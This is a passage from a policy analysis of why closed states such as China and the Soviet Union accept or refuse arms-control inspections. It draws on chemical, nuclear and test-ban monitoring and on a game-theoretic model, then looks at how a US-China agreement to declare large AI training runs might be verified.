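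Beijing also objects to inspectors assigning blame. It maintains that the OPCW team set up to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria has no basis in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It voted against the organisation's budget five years in a row from 2018 because the budget funded the team.

### Civilian reactors on a voluntary list

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards (inspections, cameras, seals and accounting records) to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, including China, choose which facilities to offer for safeguards.

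China joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed its safeguards agreement in 1988. It has now offered 30 facilities for inspection, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a production line for nuclear fuel. The agency chooses which of them to inspect.

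In 2002 China also became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. These protocols give the IAEA more information and, in states without nuclear weapons, access to undeclared places. China's version is much narrower and mainly covers its nuclear dealings with those states.

The IAEA's findings about China are correspondingly limited. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that for 2024 material in "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or had been properly withdrawn from safeguards. China is therefore allowed to withdraw material, and its weapons plants were never under safeguards. The same is true of the United States, so these exclusions do not show that China is unusually secretive. Inspections of China's civilian reactors also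 prove little, because it can lawfully make bombs elsewhere.

The arrangement does have practical uses. Chinese engineers and the IAEA worked out together how to apply safeguards to a new type of gas-cooled reactor, which should help if China wants to sell it abroad. Chinese laboratories also analyse samples for the agency.

In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing, a nuclear facility it had abandoned when construction was 85 percent complete. The foreign ministry presents the visit as evidence of Chinese restraint. The tour revealed even less than the Soviet tour of the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, because the Chongqing plant had been a tourist attraction for years.

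### Monitoring stations for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, partly because China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, but its monitoring network is already working. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sounds in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles. Each host country runs its own stations and sends the data to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

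China agreed to host eleven stations and a laboratory. It has built all of them except an infrasound station in Beijing, which still has no site. By April 2026 the treaty organisation had certified six of the stations, most recently an infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. Two more, at Xi'an and Shanghai, were going through certification.

None of the eleven stations is in Xinjiang, the western region where China's test site lies. The treaty lists the locations, so China did not choose them alone, but the locations limit how much the stations can help monitor China itself. The American seismometers that Moscow accepted in 1986 were much closer to the Soviet test range.

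This difference matters for a current dispute over whether China conducted a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in June 2020. The United States accuses China of doing so, while China says it has kept to its moratorium on testing. An explosion of that size is about the smallest that those nearby stations could have detected, and distant stations have much more trouble detecting one. Inspectors could visit the test site under the treaty only after the treaty enters into force.

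In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation at the United Nations and argued that the treaty's verification system could not enforce a complete ban. His argument is reasonable for very small explosions, but his government is one of those keeping the treaty's on-site inspections from starting.

CNN reported that month that Washington had considered reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

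### The secret at the centre of China's nuclear forces

China has about 620 nuclear warheads and will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to American estimates cited in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026). Outsiders rely on estimates because China publishes no figure. It does release some information about its forces. In September 2025 it paraded and named missiles from its land, sea and air forces. It has exchanged notices of missile launches with Russia under an agreement since 2009, and it warned the United States and others before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Foreign governments cannot learn from these disclosures how many missiles China has or where they are.

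China's official reason for staying out of talks with the United States and Russia is the size of their arsenals. The foreign ministry's 2026 report calls Chinese participation at this stage "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" and says that the two largest nuclear powers must first make deep cuts that others can verify. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), an article in a Russian foreign policy journal, estimated that if the talks covered all warheads, Russia and the United States would each have to give up at least 90 percent of theirs before China would seriously consider joining.

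The estimate dates from when China had far fewer warheads, and the required cut shrinks as its arsenal grows. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* predicts that many Chinese forces will exceed the old Russian–American limits within a few years. China can no longer describe its force as tiny, but the prediction looks premature for warheads, since even 1,000 would be well below the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy.

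A more specific reason is the fear of a disarming first strike. Savelyev (2021) argues that a treaty like START would require China to declare where its weapons are, report their movements and admit inspectors to secret sites, including its network of missile tunnels. An enemy with many more warheads could then destroy the Chinese force and still have plenty left. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on some of them surviving an attack. Savelyev writes that the promise would become a propaganda slogan if none would survive.

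The same disclosure would be more dangerous for China than it was for Russia, as a rough calculation shows. If China declared the positions of 300 missiles, an attacker with 1,550 deployed warheads could aim two at each missile and have 950 left. New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Aiming two warheads at each of those would have used 1,400 of the attacker's 1,550, and submarines at sea would have survived anyway.

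Savelyev overstates the danger when he says that verification would make China's force "totally vulnerable". China has missile submarines, and a treaty need not reveal where mobile missiles are at every moment. Under START I, Russia declared the bases of its mobile missiles but could still disperse them in a crisis. Some of what China would have to declare is already public. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs. But the photographs do not show which silos contain missiles, and an attacker who has to aim at all of them needs far more warheads. An inspector who opened the silos could tell which ones hold missiles.

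Soviet leaders once had much the same fear, and they kept refusing inspectors long after they had caught up with the United States. China's military case for secrecy is stronger than the Soviet one was in the 1970s. That case will weaken as China's arsenal grows, but the Soviet record gives little reason to expect China to change its policy soon afterwards.

### Promises before numbers

*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) argues that in arms control Beijing has valued declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while Washington has wanted numerical limits and detailed verification. China's foreign ministry accordingly describes the no-first-use promise as the most practical form of transparency, and holds that each state should decide how much more to reveal in light of its own security.

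This view follows from China's position as the weaker power. If both sides must reveal their forces, the weaker side loses more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* even suggests that a sudden end to Chinese secrecy might be a bad sign, because it could mean China was abandoning its defensive posture. Still, inspectors cannot verify a promise not to strike first. A foreign government that doubts Beijing's intentions learns little from hearing them restated and will probably plan for the largest Chinese force it considers plausible.

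China does not reject nuclear verification in principle. *Positions and views of the Government of China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) says that verification must belong to a specific disarmament treaty and that governments should not draw up a standard model in advance. This position is defensible, since the INF and START rules were each designed for particular weapons. It also suits China, which belongs to no treaty limiting its own nuclear forces.

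Chinese scientists have worked on the technical problems of verification. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, a charge Beijing denied. Chinese experts later took part in two United Nations groups on nuclear disarmament verification.

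More recently, Chinese researchers proposed a way to check whether an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes how they trained a neural network on millions of simulated objects, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others lead or low-enriched uranium. A polythene wall with 400 holes, placed between the detector and the object, scrambles the pattern of neutrons enough to hide the warhead's shape but lets through enough radiation to distinguish a real warhead from a fake. CargoScan, the restricted X-ray at Votkinsk, had a similar purpose. The Chinese results come from simulations, though, and confirming that a warhead is genuine would not ease the worry about revealing its location.

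### Talks with Washington

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over fifteen years supporting unofficial nuclear talks between American and Chinese experts. It stopped in 2019, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Fewer Chinese were taking part, and American officials were frustrated that Beijing still would not agree to official talks.

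The United States and China held an official meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China later declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In Feng's view, Beijing habitually offers dialogue, or threatens to end it, to win changes in American policy. The Taiwan dispute fits that pattern, but Beijing would also have had military reasons to avoid detailed talks.

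In November 2025 China published its first arms control white paper in twenty years, repeating its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and its support for arms control through the United Nations. The Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that the white paper has limited practical effect because it lacks operational detail and verification commitments.

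The Trump administration wanted any successor to New START to include China. During 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss the alleged nuclear test, and in September American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the talks also covered China's growing arsenal. The five nuclear-weapon states consulted one another in New York in October. They have done so since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

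The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the dialogue on nuclear risks Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen on 19 November has no timetable, and that Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that Washington was still not negotiating arms control with China or Russia.

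Two details suggest that Beijing may have become slightly more flexible. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins talks. And Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If the account is accurate, this is a much smaller demand than a 90 percent cut. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so it would keep about 1,700, nearly three times China's current total. But Trump was describing a private exchange from memory, and a halt to building would not necessarily include inspections.

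### Where Beijing draws the line

China's choices are easier to compare by what a visitor could learn in each case.

| Subject | Who checks | What they might learn | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned Japanese weapons | OPCW inspectors | How quickly Japan is destroying them | Welcomes the visits |
| Chemical industry | OPCW inspectors | Trade secrets | Accepts them, but objects to the burden |
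| Civilian nuclear sites | IAEA inspectors | Nuclear technology and stocks of material | Accepts them at sites it has offered |
| Test-ban stations | Technical staff of the treaty organisation | Data on earthquakes and explosions | Runs the stations and sends the data |
| Nuclear forces | Probably American and Russian officers | Numbers, locations and weaknesses | Refuses |

OPCW staff have visited a Chinese army institute, so military ownership does not explain which sites China opens to inspectors and which it keeps closed. China chooses which sites to place under nuclear safeguards, but it does not insist on choosing every site, since the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges it to declare any plant that meets the treaty's criteria.

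The nationality of the inspectors may matter. International organisations whose rules bind many countries carry out all the regular inspections in China, whereas a nuclear treaty would probably bring in officers from a rival power. China does cooperate directly with the United States on guarding civilian nuclear material, but the more than 300 events they have held through a joint centre in Beijing are training and technical exchanges, not inspections. No international body inspects any country's deployed nuclear forces, so China's record cannot show whether it would trust one to do so.

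The risk of military harm best explains what China has let inspectors see. A hostile government could do little against China with records from a pesticide factory or a civilian reactor, but it could use the locations of Chinese missiles to plan an attack. The test-ban stations also fit this explanation, because they can help expose a secret test but do not reveal where China keeps its weapons.

China also gained more from the inspections it accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives Beijing a legal claim on Japan. It also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which would seriously hurt China, whose chemical industry is the world's largest. Washington has asked China to join nuclear limits without offering deep cuts of its own, which Trump called "a hard thing" for him. Beijing has therefore not yet had to decide whether such cuts would justify admitting inspectors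 to its missile bases.

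## Why closed states accept inspectors: the explanations tested

Any explanation of why closed states accept inspectors must also explain why they refuse some inspections. China lets inspectors into chemical plants but not missile bases, and the Soviet Union opened its missile bases while hiding its germ weapons laboratories. Historians and political scientists have attributed the Soviet acceptance of inspections to political opening, new leaders, economic strain and American pressure, contacts among scientists, and better-designed inspections.

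### Political opening and new leaders

According to Just Security, geopolitics changed in the late 1980s, "not negotiating technique". On this view, the INF Treaty and START I became possible because ideological confrontation was easing and the Soviet Union and its allies were changing internally.

The idea that political opening led Moscow to accept inspectors fits START I, which came after contested Soviet elections and the fall of communist governments in eastern Europe. It fits the earlier agreements less well. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at Stockholm in 1986 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, more than a year before Soviet voters could choose between candidates for a national parliament. Russia later extended New START while it was jailing its best-known opposition politician, yet its military biological institutes had kept inspectors out even in the country's freest years.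 Political opening therefore did not produce the first inspections, and it was not enough to open every site.

A change of leaders fits the dates better. Savranskaya and Blanton call the INF Treaty "a logical result of the 'new thinking'", Gorbachev's view that his country could not be secure while its rivals felt threatened. Gorbachev may also have stood to gain from exposing the army's failings. Coe and Vaynman cite research suggesting that inspections would have given him more oversight of the military and the arms industry. If so, Akhromeyev's warning that foreigners would see the army's disorder was unlikely to persuade him.

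A new leader alone was not enough to bring inspections. Yuri Andropov took over from Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko from Andropov in February 1984, and neither opened Soviet military bases to inspectors. Gorbachev changed little on verification for more than a year, and he never admitted to the germ weapons programme. Soviet leaders in 1986 and 1987 had come to think that some secrets no longer mattered much, but they still protected others.

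### Pressure, scientists and inspection methods

*For Matrimony or Alimony?* (2023), a history of the last stage of the INF talks, argues that the treaty reflected the balance of power late in the Cold War and that Gorbachev wanted to stop the arms race in order to reform the Soviet system. This explains why Moscow wanted a treaty, but it explains the acceptance of inspectors only indirectly, because a government that badly needs an agreement will accept more unwelcome terms to get it. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, yet Moscow kept refusing inspectors, and it walked out of the talks when American missiles arrived in Europe in 1983. Pressure worked better in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, when Washington was withholding a treaty Gorbachev wanted.

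The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to scientists. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argues that Soviet and Western scientists and doctors who met through international networks brought the Soviet leadership new ideas about nuclear testing, missile defence and military restraint. In his account, power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that few outsiders could reach decision-makers, but a scientist who reached the top leader could see an idea become policy quickly. As Soviet politics opened up, scientists could reach more officials, but so could their opponents, and each official had less power to put a policy into effect. Political opening could therefore make concessions harder as well as easier.

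Velikhov's part in the seismic project and in the debate over SDI is the best evidence for this thesis. But diplomats won the argument over Stockholm, and Velikhov failed to get Americans into Sary Shagan. Scientists did not always favour restraint either, since Soviet biologists had helped bring about the expansion of the germ weapons programme. China's fifteen years of unofficial nuclear talks with American experts led to no inspections. Scientists seem to have made a difference mainly when leaders were already looking for a way to cooperate.

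Better inspection methods can help by checking compliance with a treaty while revealing less. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor what left a missile factory. Coe and Vaynman report that Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale site to test the equipment. Without a method of this kind, the similarity of the missiles made at Votkinsk might have prevented a treaty.

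The Soviet leadership accepted the principle of inspection before the two sides settled the methods. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev more than a year before they agreed on portal monitoring. Kennedy had offered precautions against spying in 1962, yet within a year Khrushchev was refusing even one inspection. Both episodes support Weisiger's argument in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) that two governments must be seriously open to a deal before the technical problem of enforcing it matters. Each has to think that continued competition would be worse than the concessions, and each may hold back because looking eager invites the other to ask for more.

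### Coe and Vaynman's model

A model by Coe and Vaynman helps show how several of these causes can work together. In the model, state A wants to know whether state B is arming in secret. In each round, A offers a division of whatever the two states dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. If B arms, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. Both states can gain from an agreement because arming, and any war or arms race that follows, wastes resources they could have shared.

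Monitoring must be good enough to keep B from cheating. In slightly simplified notation, this requires:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The left side is what B risks losing. S is the surplus that the agreement creates, which A can use to reward B and can withdraw if it learns that B has cheated. A learns this if B's arming succeeds, which happens with probability λ, or if it fails but A detects the attempt. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. N is what B could expect once newly armed, P is what it would get as punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes a round later. The lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

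Monitoring must also not reveal so much that A would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement:

1 + δX(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X(τ) is what A could expect from a war or arms race after learning B's secrets, and it rises with τ. The terms in k, N and C are what B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed, where C is what it could expect without an agreement. The 1 on the left stands for the current round, which the two states have already divided. The right side is everything they have to divide over time. If their alternatives add up to more than this, no division can satisfy both. The highest τ that meets the condition is a ceiling called the security requirement. An agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher than this ceiling.

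If inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, some agreement would always be possible, even if the two sides distrusted each other and cheating was tempting, because B could safely admit as many inspectors as A wanted. Without an agreement, B stays closed in the model to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

### A simplified example

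This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the model. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 70 if inspectors catch it. If they catch cheating with probability p, the state's expected gain is 30(1 − p) − 70p, or 30 − 100p. Once p reaches 0.3, the state no longer expects to gain from cheating.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to this state, and that inspections that detect cheating with probability p do harm equal to 50 times p by exposing military secrets. The state will accept a detection probability of at most 0.2, because above that the harm exceeds the value of the agreement. Deterring cheating requires at least 0.3, so no agreement is possible. If the harm is only 20 times p, the state can accept up to 0.5, and any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 will work.

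New leaders can expect less harm from exposing secrets because they think war is less likely. If the exposed secrets would do harm equal to 500 times p in a war, leaders who put the chance of war at 10 percent expect harm of 50 times p. Leaders who put it at 4 percent expect 20 times p, even though the inspectors see the same things. Narrower inspections can reduce the expected harm by the same amount without a change of leaders. If three-fifths of the harm comes from details that inspectors don't need, hiding those details also cuts the expected harm from 50 to 20 times p. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk kept most of the missile hidden in this way.

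| Change | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the state will accept | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| Exposure costs 20 times p instead of 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The agreement is worth 20 instead of 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Undetected cheating gains 15 instead of 30 | About 0.18 | 0.2 | Yes, barely |

Economic strain could make an agreement worth more to the inspected state. A ban on flight tests, like the one in the INF Treaty, could make hidden missiles less useful and so reduce the gain from cheating.

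The example treats exposure as a harm that the inspected state weighs for itself. In the full model, the ceiling depends on whether the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

### Why closed states have more to lose

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on military, economic and political affairs, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press, and the military owns the sites and helps keep the government in power. Inspectors in the closed state might learn about its other weapons, but also about a weak economy, corruption, or divisions within the army. The closed state is also harder to watch from outside, so its rivals must rely more on inspectors to be equally sure that it is complying.

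This suggests how political opening could make inspections easier to accept, even though it did not come first in the Soviet case. Inspectors can do little harm by seeing secrets that a country's newspapers have already printed. Earlier inspections can also reduce the harm, as they did at the Russian bases that reopened to inspectors in 2011.

Open states can have the same fear, however. In the early 1930s Britain, a democracy, opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried that France would no longer believe Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors, but not armies or air forces. Akhromeyev's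 objection to inspections in 1986 was much the same as Britain's.

How intrusive inspections must be also depends on what is banned. A ban on producing nuclear material requires inspectors to visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are usually large and few in number. A government could turn the material into bombs on a smaller scale, at many military bases, and pass this off as work on conventional explosives, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspections. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted access to those bases may have been asking for an agreement that Iran could not safely accept.

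One explanation of the INF Treaty is that the trade-off changed from severe to mild because Washington narrowed its demands and Soviet leaders came to see less danger in inspections. This explanation fits the second round of talks better than the first, which failed over missile numbers.

The model assumes that both sides know how much harm exposure would do, whereas in the INF case Moscow's estimate of that harm fell. A lower estimate makes an agreement easier, but the model does not explain why anyone would lower it. New leaders are the most likely reason, since Akhromeyev and Shevardnadze looked at the same army and came to opposite conclusions.

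### Iraq's refusal

In Iraq, inspectors might have uncovered secrets that protected Saddam Hussein's life. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and the United States, convinced that the programmes were continuing, invaded in 2003.

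The United States had spent much of this period trying to help Iraqis overthrow their president, Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Inspectors who interviewed its staff or searched the presidential palaces would have learned how he protected himself. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security.

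Iraq suggests a limit to what pressure can achieve. Sanctions and air strikes gave Saddam more to gain from an agreement, but the campaign against him also gave him good reason to fear how Washington would use what the inspectors learned. Gorbachev faced much less danger, because American officials wanted to change Soviet policy but were not using inspections to organise a coup.

In principle, an independent monitor could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. The CIA's use of the United Nations teams shows why a government might not trust a monitor to limit itself to that.

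Coe and Vaynman go further, concluding that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. This is too confident, because by their own account Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it a separate reason to avoid permanent inspections. Washington might also have kept seeking Saddam's removal after an agreement.

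Soviet officials restricted visits to their germ weapons institutes in similar ways, but they were hiding a huge illegal programme. A rival who knows only that a government is obstructing inspectors cannot tell whether it is hiding a violation or protecting its security.

### Uncertainty after political change

New leaders also affect what their rivals believe. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that arms control becomes more likely when political change makes adversaries unsure of each other. This contradicts the common view that uncertainty makes cooperation harder and war more likely.

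The book's central term is domestic political volatility, meaning significant changes in a state's politics that might lead to a different foreign policy. New leaders, new cabinets and public unrest all count. If Washington is 90 percent sure that Moscow has strong reasons to cheat, it will probably not negotiate. If a new Soviet leader takes office and the estimate falls to 60 percent, Washington still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but an agreement now has a reasonable chance of working. It can take the risk if intrusive monitoring protects it against a mistake. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that had relied on informal cooperation become less sure of each other and write a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

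Vaynman has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states in that period. A 2014 dissertation with the same title as the book tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Vaynman found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other factors. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations. These results support a link between volatility and agreements, but they do not prove that uncertainty causes it. New leaders may want agreements more often than leaders who have spent years defending an old policy.

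In the book's chapter on the INF Treaty, Vaynman finds that Gorbachev's rise made American officials less certain of Soviet intentions, which gave both sides room to design a treaty with intrusive monitoring. Moscow probably also became less certain of Washington's intentions after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 congressional elections. In an evaluation that December, Kataev described Reagan as being in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Washington had become more serious about limiting weapons, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

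This argument explains American behaviour better than Soviet behaviour. Doubts about Gorbachev gave Washington a reason to risk a treaty and to insist on inspectors, but Moscow still had to decide that it could safely let them in. New leaders also took power in Moscow in 1982 and 1984, and neither succession produced a treaty. Vaynman's claim is about likelihood, so these cases don't refute it, but they suggest that the new leader's aims mattered a great deal.

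*Same as the Old Boss?*, a study of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, argues that doubts about a new leader's resolve can also lead both sides to take steps that increase the risk of war. It predicts a greater risk with autocrats who inherit their predecessors' supporters, a description that fits Gorbachev in 1985 quite well. The two arguments are compatible, since the same doubts might lead one government to test a new leader with threats and another to test him with an offer.

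Volatility is different from liberalisation, since a coup, a food riot or a hardliner's rise to power can make a government less predictable without giving its public any new freedom. Vaynman argues that states need not know whether a rival's new leaders are reformers, and that they often judge this poorly at the time. Glasnost may have added to American uncertainty about Gorbachev, but on this theory a change of leader could have been enough.

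The Belfer Center's *Arms Control Under Uncertainty*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, also applies the argument to the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran is the most relevant to closed states. Hassan Rouhani became its president in 2013, but its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, kept his power. In 2015 Iran accepted intensive monitoring of its civilian nuclear sites without having opened up politically. The promise of sanctions relief also gave it a strong reason to agree.

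### What one country's history cannot settle

Between 1985 and 1987, a new Soviet leader was trying to reform a weak economy and listening to scientists with Western contacts, while American laboratories were developing better ways to monitor factories. Historians cannot measure how much each cause contributed, because they all coincided in a single case. The causes also influenced one another. Economic trouble may have helped persuade the Politburo to choose Gorbachev, who then listened to Velikhov.

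The first inspections took place before the elections of 1989, so the elections cannot have caused them. But the order of events does not show whether a new leader with no interest in glasnost would have made the same decisions. Gorbachev may have let Soviet citizens criticise the state and let foreigners inspect its missiles because he believed that secrecy was doing the country more harm than good.

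Other countries are only partly comparable to the Soviet Union. China and Iran accepted inspectors without a political opening, but mainly at civilian sites. Russia admitted inspectors to nuclear bases while its politics were closing, but Americans had been inspecting such bases since the 1990s. Of these states, only the Soviet Union was letting a rival's officers into working missile bases for the first time, and its leader was also beginning to open its politics.

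## What this implies for an AI agreement with China

A verified AI agreement would require China to let outsiders check computing sites that may serve its armed forces, and China has always refused inspections of its nuclear forces. In late 2026 the United States and China were holding official talks about AI risks, but their public statements did not include any binding limit on AI development or offer of verification.

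### Official contacts in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That round's first session took place in September 2026 as part of the regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

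Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

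On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and a drone that picks its own target might break only the first version of the promise. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.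 relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also told an American television network that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T.

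A promise to keep humans involved would be very difficult to verify, because an inspector who examined a weapon could not tell how commanders would use it in a war. Such a promise resembles China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Beijing has some reason to want common rules on misuse and crisis communication. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Chinese officials worry about American companies developing powerful cyber tools and denying them to China, while Chinese networks remain exposed. But Beijing also hopes to overtake the United States with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, so it is unlikely to want a general slowdown.

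Washington wants to keep its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Chow reports that some former American officials favour the talks partly because the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Khrushchev suspected that American inspectors would seek the same kind of information about the Soviet Union.

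### An agreement to declare large training runs

Developers make an AI model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a huge amount of data. Training takes a great deal of compute, which is processing power from specialised chips in data centres.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of training and stop dangerous research. Daley examines a more modest agreement. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would violate the agreement. Companies could still train models of any size. The agreement would only give each government some warning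 of what the other was building.

In this version, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could request access to a site if they did not match. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and its consequences.

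A rough calculation shows how precise the monitoring would have to be. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order, later revoked by Trump, required companies to report training runs. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, the time needed is:

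seconds = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

With 100,000 chips, a run would reach the threshold in 29 days. With 10,000 it would take about 290 days, and with 1,000 about eight years. Monitors could therefore ignore small clusters, at least at first, but would have to keep close track of the total. If China had a million such chips and one percent were missing from the inventory, those 10,000 would be enough for a secret run in less than ten months. The INF declarations differed from the first count by roughly one percent, so an AI inventory would have to be more accurate than they were.

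### Chips, buildings and hidden sites

Outsiders can estimate part of China's chip stock without China's help, because Nvidia knows how many chips it sells and export licences record the legal sales. They know much less about smuggled chips and those China makes itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where machines containing restricted Nvidia chips were going.

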